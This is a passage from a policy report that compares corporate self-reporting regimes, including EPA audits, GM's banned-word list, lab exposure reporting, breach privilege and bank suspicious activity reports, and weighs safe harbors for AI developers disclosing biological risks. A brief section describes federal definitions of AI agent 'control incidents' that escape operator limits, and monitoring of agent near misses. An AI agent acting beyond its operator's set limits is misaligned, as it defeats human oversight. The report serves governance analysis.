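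An EPA official told the Los Angeles Times that the penalty was the agency's largest administrative fine "not by a little, by a lot". But it was about 0.04% of DuPont's sales that year, which were more than $26 billion. A fine at the EU AI Act's maximum rate of 3% would have been roughly $800 million.

The other costs were much larger. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA*, quoting a local newspaper, reports that DuPont had set aside $108 million for a lawsuit over polluted water and might have to pay up to $235 million more for medical monitoring. In 2017, DuPont and a company it had spun off agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 injury claims. A manager who expected costs of that size and limits on a profitable product would hardly have worried about a $10 million fine. A $15,000 amnesty would not have changed the decision either, because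 the EPA could not shield DuPont from the lawsuits.

The EPA said the 2005 settlement sent "a strong message" to other companies. Five years later, DuPont paid $3.3 million to settle claims that it had again failed to report possible health risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### Penalty relief and the threat of inspection

In 1995 the EPA began offering permanent relief through its Audit Policy, which covers most environmental laws. Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* explains that the policy reduces or eliminates civil penalties if a company finds a violation through a documented audit, discloses it and corrects it within 60 days. The company may still have to pay back any money it saved by breaking the rules. The policy also excludes the violations a regulator would most want to hear about, those that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent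 danger.

Researchers disagree about why companies use the policy. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, compared a comprehensive dataset of disclosures under the policy with regulators' enforcement activity. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed. This suggests that a promise of leniency works better when companies think they may be inspected.

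*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, a 2006 study in *Criminology*, found instead that inspections and enforcement did not appear to increase disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that regulators had caught breaking the law in the same period.

That result is hard to interpret because of the comparison group. Regulators had caught every company in the group, presumably often through inspections, so it probably included unusually many inspected companies. If inspections also encourage companies to confess, the comparison could easily hide that effect. Short and Toffel's finding is therefore more convincing on this point, although regulators do not choose whom to inspect at random. They tend to inspect facilities with problems, which also have more to disclose.

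The studies are more consistent about what companies report. In the 2006 study, large companies used the policy more than small ones, and companies were more likely to use it for paperwork violations than for illegal emissions or permit breaches. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared disclosed violations with those the EPA found itself and also concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor.

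An amnesty for AI developers could produce the same pattern. A growing number of disclosures would then look like success even if companies did not disclose their most important findings.

Disclosure can still be a sign of real effort. In *Virtue or Else*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short reports that companies that commit to policing themselves comply better afterwards, but only under certain conditions. In her research with Toffel, one condition was heavy regulatory surveillance. A state office should therefore not treat a candid AI filing as a reason to stop checking on the developer.

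### General Motors' list of words

Companies can also avoid reporting by controlling how employees describe a problem. In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position during driving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars, and the company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. US law requires a carmaker to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a car has a safety defect.

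Investigators found a 2008 training presentation that told GM employees how to write about problems with its vehicles. It listed more than 60 words and phrases to avoid, including colorful ones such as "death trap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also words an engineer needs, such as "safety" and "defect". Employees were to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

Some of this advice is defensible. An engineer who writes "death trap" after one bad test drive may be wrong, and a jury may read the phrase years later without seeing the tests that disproved it. But "safety" and "defect" are the words that determine whether a carmaker has to notify the government. If employees never use them, the company can go a long time without anyone stating in writing that it has something to report. An AI company could create the same problem by discouraging evaluators from writing "uplift"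 or "over the threshold".

GM's engineers had noticed the switch problem by 2005 and classified it as a matter of customer convenience, several years before the presentation, so the word list did not cause the original mistake. That classification probably did more harm than any banned word, because it meant that a stalling car did not need an urgent repair. Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. The belief had spread whether or not a lawyer had ever given such an instruction.

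In a consent order of May 2014, GM admitted that it had notified NHTSA late and agreed to pay $35 million, which was the most the agency could then demand and about two hours of GM's revenue. NHTSA also required GM to disavow advice that diluted a safety message and to encourage employees to raise safety concerns. Congress later tripled the maximum penalty to $105 million.

Criminal prosecutors added more to the total. In 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle charges that included concealing the defect from NHTSA. Prosecutors could bring the concealment charge because the law clearly required GM to disclose the defect.

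As with DuPont, a private lawsuit did much to expose the problem. The parents of a woman who died in a 2010 crash sued GM, and their lawyer's expert compared switches from different years and found that someone had changed the part without changing its number. Legal discovery may have made GM's employees more guarded in writing, but it also helped reveal what the company had failed to report.

### Exposures in biological laboratories

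The US government keeps a list of dangerous pathogens called "select agents", such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, and a laboratory must register before working with one. If a select agent is lost or stolen, infects or exposes a worker, or escapes its containment equipment, the laboratory must immediately notify the federal select agent program and send a written form within seven days. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program jointly.

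Congress barred federal agencies from releasing these notifications under the Freedom of Information Act, partly because an attacker could learn from them which laboratory holds which pathogen. California gave a very similar reason for keeping AI filings secret.

In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University was exposed to *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long and debilitating fever, while cleaning a chamber used to infect animals. She became ill, and doctors identified the infection in April. Later that year, blood tests suggested three other workers had been exposed to the organism that causes Q fever. The university did not report either incident to the CDC.

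A small watchdog group in Austin, the Sunshine Project, uncovered both cases. Its director, Edward Hammond, requested the university's records under Texas law, which covers public universities. The federal exemption applies only to federal agencies, so it did not block his request. The university reported the *Brucella* infection in April 2007, a year late, and the CDC suspended the university's select-agent research that June. In 2008 the university paid $1 million, then by far the largest fine in the program's history.

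The suspension probably hurt more than the fine, since it stopped work in several laboratories for months and threatened the university's reputation with the agencies that funded it. But a laboratory that expects the government to close it after an honest report has a strong reason to keep quiet, unless it believes that the government will treat concealment more harshly. The CDC was right to suspend Texas A&M, which had concealed an infection. If it had done so after a prompt report of one accident, other laboratories would have learned that reporting is punished.

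In 2008, $1 million was a lot of money for a university department. California's maximum penalty for an AI developer is the same amount per violation, so a state that wanted an equal deterrent would need a much larger fine or a power comparable to suspending the research.

AI developers are also harder to catch than Texas A&M. The university had to answer an outsider's request for its records, and its infected worker had a doctor and a medical file. Of the ways DuPont, GM and Texas A&M were exposed, only discovery in a lawsuit would give outsiders access to a developer's files, and that normally happens after someone has been hurt.

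Routine reports show that the federal duty to report has some effect. CDC staff counted 727 reports of possible thefts, losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, including 11 infections. Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. In 2014, a government scientist clearing out a cold room in Maryland found vials of smallpox that had been there since the 1950s. They were not in any inventory, and decades of inspections and reporting rules had not led anyone to them. The government then ordered a wider search of federal laboratories, which found more unregistered dangerous material.

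## Legal privilege and compulsory reports: cybersecurity and banking

General Motors tried to control the words its engineers wrote. Hacked companies often go further and ask their investigators not to write a report. Lawyers usually give that instruction, and some have told researchers why. Banks have nearly the opposite problem. They face large penalties for failing to report suspicious customers, and they send the US government millions of reports a year.

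### How lawyers came to run breach investigations

A company that discovers a breach needs technical specialists to find out how the intruders got in. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains how lawyers came to direct this work. The first breaches that companies had to announce mostly involved customers' personal data, and lawsuits were among the largest costs. Insurers covered those costs, so they wanted a lawyer involved from the start. They kept the arrangement for ransomware attacks, which lead to lawsuits less often. By 2018 lawyers were coordinating the response to more than 4,000 incidents a year.

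Hiring investigators through a law firm is legally attractive because of *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 tax case that extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant who was helping a lawyer advise a client. If the firm also receives the investigators' findings, it can argue that they are privileged too.

Insurers also give a few law firms a great deal of influence. In *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) found one law firm on about 80% of the approved-firm lists published by 24 cyber insurers. Investigators depend on such firms for their next job. One told the researchers that he treated the lawyer, rather than the breached company, as his most important client.

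### Capital One and Clark Hill

In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The day after the bank discovered the theft, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Together they hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report set out how the breach happened, which controls had failed and what the bank should fix.

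Capital One's customers sued over the breach, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report. The court found that Capital One had not shown the report would have been substantially different if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The bank had Mandiant on retainer before the breach, first paid it from a business budget, and shared the report with dozens of employees.

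The following year a federal court in Washington ruled against Clark Hill, a law firm that had been hacked and was being sued by a former client. Clark Hill had shared its investigators' report with its own IT staff and the FBI. The judge concluded that it had wanted the investigators' security expertise, not help with legal advice. Clark Hill should have known the rules, since five insurers list it as an approved adviser for companies that suffer breaches.

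Other companies, including Experian and Marriott, have kept investigators' documents from their opponents in court. Judges differ in how much weight they give to who hired and paid the investigators, what the contract says, who read the report and whether it recommends repairs. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025), a post on a data-breach news site, relays one law firm's advice to assume that privilege will not cover communications with investigators.

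These rulings give companies a reason to conduct investigations in less useful ways. A company weakens its claim to privilege if it shares the report with the engineers who could fix the problem, asks for recommendations, or hires investigators who already know the network.

### What the lawyers and investigators said

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 to learn how companies had responded. They spoke with 28 lawyers, 20 investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others, including regulators. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and used a common set of questions, with follow-ups. The researchers then sent participants a summary and invited corrections, which led to only minor changes.

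None of the 23 lawyers in the main round of interviews always encouraged a written report. About half normally told investigators not to produce one. One lawyer said that the share of his investigations ending in a written report had fallen from about three quarters before the Capital One ruling to at most a quarter now. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because a report would have to record everything the company had done wrong.

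Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. One told them to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers wanted recommendations left out. One explained that if a report lists nine repairs and the client makes three, a plaintiff can blame the next breach on the six it skipped.

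Several lawyers were more willing to ask for a report if the company had good security, and less willing if its security was very poor or a lawsuit seemed likely. The worst failures were therefore the least likely to be written down, and anyone who studied the surviving reports would get too favorable a picture. The same could happen with confidential filings on biological risk if developers documented reassuring tests thoroughly and discussed alarming ones by phone.

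Many lawyers said that advising the client orally was enough. Investigators disagreed, because the employee who hears the advice may leave, and reading out 7,000 internet addresses to block is impractical. IT directors also find it harder to get money for repairs without a report to show.

Regulators' success in getting information depended on how much power they had. One law firm never gave them documents and answered their questions only orally. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, because his client would need its goodwill again, but saw little benefit in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, which he thought either lacked the staff to bring a case or punished companies whether or not they had cooperated. A state insurance regulator that could revoke a company's license generally got what it asked for, while another regulator had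 almost stopped asking whether a report existed.

Contracts can require companies to share findings despite their lawyers' caution. The payment card industry requires companies that lose card data to hire a certified investigator and share the findings with a body that represents the card brands. Investigators still produce these findings, and companies accept that plaintiffs may get them.

### Tests before a breach

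A biological capability test most closely resembles the security testing that companies do before an attack, such as paying specialists to try to break in, rather than an investigation afterward. Courts rarely treat such testing as privileged. After hackers breached the health insurer Premera Blue Cross in 2015, a court refused to treat audits from the two years before the breach as privileged, because they were an ordinary part of running the business.

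Schwarcz and colleagues found limited evidence that fear of legal discovery had badly harmed companies' security testing. Most participants thought the benefits of preventing an attack far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would read the test results, though a few lawyers worried that some clients would test less.

Lawyers' involvement harmed the wording of security assessments more than the testing. Several lawyers said they tried to prevent assessments that made their client's security look bad, particularly those with red warning labels. One said that after a test with terrible results, he told the specialists to leave the report as a draft. Lawyers defended some of these changes by saying that security companies exaggerate problems to sell more services.

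This suggests that AI developers would keep running biological tests despite the risk of lawsuits but would describe bad results more mildly. The comparison may be too optimistic about testing, though. A company usually benefits from finding a hole in its network because it can then close it, whereas a developer that finds its model can help novices make a virus may have to delay a product.

### Limits of the interviews

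These interviews are the most direct evidence in any field that fear of discovery reduces what companies write down. Lawyers said that they themselves tell investigators to write less, and they had little reason to invent a practice that makes them look bad. Investigators and insurers described the same practice.

This evidence comes from interviews, and Woods and colleagues did not count reports before and after the Capital One ruling. A figure such as "fewer than 5%" is one person's estimate. The researchers did not track how many people declined to take part, so participants may have had stronger views than their colleagues. They recruited heavily among firms that work with insurers and did not interview companies' own general counsels. They also warn that people tend not to blame their own profession for bad outcomes, and that participants could not reliably say whether the practices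 had made security worse.

Lower fees may explain part of the decline. Insurers often negotiate discounts of around 30%, and a formal report takes time to write. Some lawyers may also stress privilege because it keeps them in charge of the work. The Capital One ruling is probably also a cause, since many lawyers from different firms, relying on different insurers, cited it, but nobody has measured how large its effect is.

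### The 2015 and 2022 cyber laws

Congress has tried twice to make companies more willing to tell the government about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers voluntary sharing of measures that block an attack and of threat indicators, such as the address of a server that hackers are using. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the act limits liability for sharing, exempts the shared information from public-records requests and preserves legal privileges. It also includes an antitrust exemption and restricts agencies from using an indicator to regulate the lawful activities of the company that sent it.

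A threat indicator mainly describes the attacker, and a company can share a hostile address without explaining why its own defenses failed. The act therefore makes it easier to share the information that was already least embarrassing. A developer's report on its own model is much closer to the forensic report that lawyers prefer not to have.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 deals with more sensitive information. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, banking and health care to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. In return, the act gives these protections:

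- Nobody can sue a company for submitting a required report.
- Courts and regulators cannot receive the report in evidence, and litigants cannot obtain it in discovery. This also applies to drafts and other records created solely to prepare it.
- The report is exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and submitting it does not waive privilege.
- Federal and state agencies cannot base enforcement against the company on information they obtained solely from the report. There is an exception for agencies that accept the report in place of one they require themselves.

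A company that fails to report can lose this treatment. CISA may first ask it for information and then issue a subpoena. If the company's answer to the subpoena suggests grounds for a regulatory or criminal case, CISA may pass that answer to the Attorney General or a regulator. A company is therefore better off reporting than waiting for officials to ask, which is not clearly true under the state AI laws.

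Schwarcz and colleagues argue that neither law removes the fear that shared information will turn up in an unrelated lawsuit. That is a fair criticism of the 2015 act but too strong for the 2022 act, which expressly keeps the report out of court. But they are right that the 2022 act does not protect the investigation behind the report. Server logs, staff messages and a forensic report written to repair the network were not created solely for CISA, so plaintiffs can still seek them. If an AI law copied this clause, the families' lawyers could not use the April summary from the earlier example in court, but they could still seek the trial data and the virologists' emails.

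| | Cyber sharing, 2015 act | Cyber incidents, 2022 act | Banks' suspicious activity reports | California SB 53 risk summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is filing compulsory? | No | Yes, once the final rule takes effect | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Can the public request the filing? | No | No | No, and unauthorized disclosure is a crime | No |
| Immunity from suits over the act of filing? | Yes | Yes | Yes | None stated |
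| Can plaintiffs obtain the filing? | No general bar | No | No | Probably, from the developer |
| Can regulators use it against the filer? | Restricted | Restricted | Yes | Yes |

### Participation, lapses and delays

The 2015 act led to a free government service, Automated Indicator Sharing, that passes threat indicators between computers. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* quotes the Homeland Security inspector general's finding that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. Over the same period, indicator sharing fell by 93%.

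The legal protection stayed the same throughout, so it cannot have caused the fall, and the fall does not show that immunity fails to encourage sharing. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the indicators dropped because a key federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns about transferring its data. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* adds that CISA did too little to recruit and keep participants. The figures also cover only one service, and companies can share under the act in other ways. Still, they show that legal protection is not enough to sustain a reporting system that its users find unhelpful. Few participants had ever contributed indicators of their own, and the indicators they received had long been of poor quality. A year after the inspector general's report, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated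 Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the agency still had no final plan for the service's future.

Congress let the law lapse on 30 September 2025 and did not revive it until November, which provides a better test. If companies shared information only because of the immunity, sharing should have dropped sharply. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the lapse appears to have had a limited effect, while officials and executives told Cybersecurity Dive that the government might be receiving less information. Neither publication gives a count. Companies may also have expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively, as it did, so even an accurate count would be weak evidence of how they would respond to a permanent repeal.

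The law lapsed again briefly in early 2026, and the latest extension ends on 11 December. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House has passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035, but by early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Companies cannot be sure what legal protection they will have for information they share next month. An AI safe harbor with an expiry date would have the same weakness, since developers would have to plan tests and filings around that date.

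The 2022 act has no such expiry date, but its duty to report starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. There has therefore been little or no time to see whether the strongest protection for compulsory cyber reports leads to frank reporting.

### Banks' suspicious activity reports

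Banks have filed protected, compulsory reports for decades. A US bank must normally file a suspicious activity report within 30 days of noticing a transaction of $5,000 or more that may involve money laundering or certain other crimes. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and the bank may not tell the customer about it. Courts have refused to let litigants obtain these reports, although litigants can still get the ordinary account records behind them. Federal law also protects the bank if the customer sues it for reporting.

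Banks can face very large penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, which had left thousands of suspicious transactions unreported. But a bank that reports an innocent customer usually faces no penalty and loses only staff time.

The economist Előd Takáts analyzed the result in "A Theory of 'Crying Wolf'" (2011). A bank can rarely be certain whether a transaction is criminal, and the authorities judge its decision later, when they know more. If the fine for missing a criminal is large enough, the bank reports transactions that it considers almost certainly innocent. Officials then receive more reports but learn less from each one.

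A simplified version of the bank's decision shows why. It should report if

*psF > c*

where *p* is the chance that the transaction is criminal, *s* the chance that the authorities would later discover a crime the bank had missed, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of a report. Suppose *s* is 10% and a report costs $100. With a fine of $100,000, the bank reports anything with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. With a fine of $10 million, it reports anything above 0.01%, or one chance in ten thousand.

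Suppose the bank has 1,000 transactions with a 20% chance of being criminal and 99,000 with a 0.1% chance. Under the smaller fine it files 1,000 reports, and about 200 of them concern real crimes. Under the larger fine it files all 100,000, and about 299 concern real crimes. Officials who can investigate only 500 reports, and who cannot tell which ones worried the bank most, would find about 100 crimes in the first case and one or two in the second. Takáts recommends lowering the fines and charging banks a small fee for each report, so that they have a reason to leave out the weakest.

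Banks filed about 81,000 reports in 1997 and about 523,000 in 2005. All types of financial institution together filed about 4.7 million in the 2024 fiscal year. This growth alone doesn't prove that banks file defensively, because electronic payments and fraud also grew, and the law now covers more kinds of business.

Evidence on how many reports officials use is mixed. In a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about 4% of its reports. Europol estimated in 2017 that EU authorities further investigated about 10% of such reports. But banks do not see most of the use, because investigators search the database without telling them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and reported in 2020 that more than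 72% had used banks' reports in investigations, including reports on large cash transactions. Because investigators can search old reports, one that nobody reads for three years can still identify a suspect's second bank account. This weakens the "crying wolf" argument, but searching helps only when an investigator already has a name to look up.

The threat of heavy penalties has not always stopped banks from avoiding knowledge of suspicious transactions. According to federal prosecutors, U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts its monitoring software produced to what its staff could handle. When employees sampled transactions just below the cutoff for alerts, they found that between 30% and 80% should have been reported. The bank stopped the sampling, and in 2018 it agreed to pay $613 million in penalties.

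In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators tried to reduce paperwork by telling banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file. That should remove one reason for reporting doubtful cases, since a bank that had to explain in writing why it did not file a report might find it easier to file one.

### Which failure is likelier for AI developers

Banks also differ from AI developers in that they file suspicious activity reports about their customers, while a developer reporting a biological capability describes its own product. Immunity from customers' lawsuits removes most of a bank's legal risk from reporting, but a developer fears lawsuits from people its model might harm and restrictions from officials. The millions of reports that financial institutions file about their customers are therefore poor evidence that secrecy and immunity would persuade a company to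 describe its own failings.

The number of AI filings is unlikely to overwhelm an office that receives them. If ten large developers each sent a quarterly summary to California, New York and Illinois, the three states would receive a total of 120 a year, many of them nearly identical, and one official could read them all. Banks file many reports partly because software flags transactions automatically, whereas a developer may finish only a few major biological tests a year, and an expert must interpret each one.

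The penalties also encourage developers to write too little. A bank risks hundreds of millions of dollars for failing to file reports, while a developer that files a thin summary in California risks $1 million, and only if the state can prove a violation. Europe's larger fines give developers more reason to pad a model report, but an official with scientific help could review one long report much more easily than investigators can review millions of short bank reports.

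Developers are therefore more likely to act like companies that have suffered a breach. They would run the test, discuss the worst results with lawyers on a call, and file a summary based on whatever someone wrote down. Protecting the summary from discovery would help developers word it more candidly, but it could not add opinions that evaluators never recorded.

For cyberattacks, Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for the records of a company's response and a separate duty to preserve and disclose specific evidence. They would not extend the privilege to tests done before an attack, because they found little sign that fear of lawsuits was distorting those tests. By that reasoning, the duty to keep evidence suits biological findings better than the privilege does. A state could require each evaluator to sign a short assessment before the lawyers see the draft, and require the developer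 to keep it with the trial data. Every evaluator would then have to record an assessment, though some would still write cautiously because plaintiffs might eventually obtain it.

Defensive filing would become a danger if legislators required developers to report near misses by AI agents. Monitoring software can flag an agent's odd behavior thousands of times a day, much as a bank's software flags payments. A large fine for each unreported near miss would encourage developers to report every flag.

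## Safe harbors proposed for AI developers

An evaluator who has to sign an assessment will want to know who could later use it against her company. A safe harbor can settle that in advance, but the term is used for very different protections, from keeping one document out of court to stopping injured people from suing at all.

In the earlier example, the developer told California in its April summary that two of five virologists thought its model had passed the danger threshold. Lawmakers could protect only the summary, so that the families' lawyers could not show it to a jury. They could extend the protection to the analysis behind it, such as the virologists' written opinions, or even to the facts, such as the trial scores. Each extension would make it harder for the families to prove what the company knew. Lawmakers could also grant immunity from the suit itself, which would block the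 families' case regardless of the evidence.

Lawmakers also have to decide whom a safe harbor binds. A regulator's promise not to fine a developer doesn't stop victims' families from suing or prosecutors from bringing charges. In return for protection, the developer usually has to report quickly and completely, and often has to fix the problem. It loses the protection for serious misconduct, such as hiding a result.

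A safe harbor may protect a report without protecting the evidence investigators find by using it, a gap that is easy to overlook. For example, an attorney general might read the April summary and then subpoena the trial data. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court let the government compel a witness to testify as long as prosecutors used neither the testimony nor any evidence derived from it. Prosecutors had to prove that their evidence came from somewhere else, which is hard to do. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under this kind of immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. A federal appeals court later set aside his convictions because witnesses at his trial might have drawn on his testimony. If an AI safe harbor covered derived evidence, a developer could file early and broadly, then argue that every later investigation had started from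 its filing.

### What the proposals would protect

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a safe harbor in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* before any of the state laws existed. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or at AI policy research institutes. They want developers to report to the government, to one another and to independent experts, but they acknowledge that reporting could expose a developer to lawsuits. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. As a remedy, they propose protecting developers from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework".

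That phrase could mean several things. It might block only suits over the act of reporting, such as a business partner's claim that the developer revealed the partner's secrets. It might keep the report out of evidence in the families' suit. On the broadest reading, a developer that took part could not be liable for a danger it had reported. Kolt and colleagues suggest environmental and financial regulation as models, but the two offer different protections. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA reduces its own penalties, while the law on suspicious activity reports protects a bank from lawsuits by its customers.

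The proposal is much more precise about what developers would report. Its list for biology includes test results that show how much a model improves on existing non-AI methods, and whether a user could learn from it how to acquire or make a pandemic pathogen. A developer would also describe the evaluation team's size and skills and any special tools the team gave the model, and would report all of this even if nobody had been hurt.

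Kolt and colleagues also want penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors to help detect it. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. The advantage over a fine is that the government already holds the money and doesn't have to win a lawsuit to keep it, though someone would still have to judge whether a developer had acted in good faith.

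In September 2026, GovAI recommended piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting. Under the same package of recommendations, independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, regulators would specify what data developers must preserve, and officials would check that developers had made the repairs they promised. These measures would make safe harbors less risky to offer, because investigators with access to preserved data could discover what a report omitted.

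A pilot is sensible because little is known about how legal protection affects candor, but it would be hard to evaluate. With only around ten large developers, officials could not expect a clear statistical result from assigning half of them to a protected group. They could instead ask an independent scientist to compare each filing with the raw test results, before and after the protection began, and count the unfavorable findings the filing omitted, since the number of filings alone would show very little.

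Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from some civil suits in exchange for public disclosure, not confidential reporting. The immunity would apply when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses a developer's product and an error harms a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behavior, and update them within 30 days of discovering a new kind of failure. A developer would lose the immunity for reckless or willful misconduct. The families in our example are not clients of a professional who used the model, so the act would not affect their suit. It would also be a poor way to get biological results to the government, since a developer cannot safely publish the details that matter most.

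Before later amendments, the 2025 version of California bill SB 813 would have given developers a defense against some injury claims if a private body approved by the state had certified their model. Developers would have earned this protection by meeting the certifier's standards, whether or not they told the state anything about a particular test. A certifier could review biological results, perhaps more expertly than a state office. But it would also depend on developers for its income, and a developer could seek out a lenient certifier.

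Texas has already enacted a narrower protection. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through its own testing, including attempts to make the model misbehave. This gives companies one less reason to avoid testing. However, the act mostly prohibits building AI with harmful intent, so a developer whose model unexpectedly helps novices with virology has probably not violated it. The developer can also learn of the danger without informing anyone.

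| Proposal or law | What the developer does | What it gets in return | Does it cover a biological finding with no incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Reports tests, incidents and safeguards | Protection from liability "arising from participation" | Yes, explicitly |
| GovAI | Reports incidents and near misses early and candidly | A pilot safe harbor | Only if regulators count the finding as a near miss |
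| RISE Act | Publishes and updates model documents | Immunity for errors when professionals use the product | Not for victims of an attack |
| SB 813, 2025 version | Obtains a private certificate | A defense against some injury claims | Possibly, through the certifier's tests |
| Texas act | Finds a violation through testing | Protection from state liability for that violation | Rarely, because a dangerous capability is not in itself a violation |

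### The federal shift in autumn 2026

The White House began with a warning in October, when the leaders of its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At a meeting on 15 October, the group adopted a charter that gave it until mid-February to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks, including biosecurity, from the President's science advisers. But it discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, so it was unclear what it would do to a company that ignored the warning.

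*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that the Force is not a regulator. The Force was demanding reports even though no federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills on incident reporting and on oversight of advanced models have stalled in Congress, and the accord that AI chief executives signed in September doesn't require them to notify regulators either.

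The technical guidance that followed covers a different danger from the one in our example. Hoefer explains that federal agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and thereby compromises the limits its operator had set. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. A model that helps a novice grow a virus at the novice's request is following instructions, so its help is neither a control incident nor a near miss, and a developer could follow the guidance carefully without ever reporting it.

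The Force met on November 12, and press accounts disagree about whom it wanted to protect. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an article in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News that relays Bloomberg's reporting, cites an unnamed official. It says the Force recommended that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. As described, this looks like a safe harbor for developers.

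According to a Reuters report carried by CNA and based on a statement from an administration spokesperson, Emil Michael, the defense official building the reporting system, described progress on standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The White House task force separately discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks and weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences". Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes relief for companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed, quoting a passage about "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place".

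The attributed statement and the quoted words are better evidence than a secondhand account of an anonymous official, and both describe victims of attacks, so the relief is most likely for companies attacked with AI. The accounts may overlap, because AI developers are also targets, and one whose model weights were stolen might qualify as a victim. A developer that reports what its own model can do would not, and none of these accounts describes relief for reporting a biological test result.

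Even victims get less protection from the recommendation than they would from a statute. It urges agencies not to act, but each agency decides for itself, and a new head can change course when the year is over. It also cannot stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from taking legal action. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* describes the same limit in a presidential memorandum of August 2026, which lets approved companies attack foreign criminal networks. The memorandum purports to protect them from federal prosecution but does not protect them from civil suits over collateral damage.

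Developers may not know what they need protection from. On 4 November, Michael said the Force would publish all laws and regulations that apply to AI laboratories within a week or two, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He hoped this would reassure the public, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write rules that could kill the industry.

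By December the administration was again focusing on internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones concerns legal protection for candid reporting, but an auditor could make a future safe harbor more credible by checking filings against test data.

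Congress could offer firmer protection. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an edited podcast from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, points to signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a presidential veto. The podcast presents this as hopeful but uncertain, and lawmakers who support mandatory reporting may not support protecting the companies that report.

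### Would victims lose their evidence?

The families in our example have a strong objection to any safe harbor that covers the April summary. The summary is the clearest proof that the company knew of the danger, and they would lose that evidence in a case where sixty people died.

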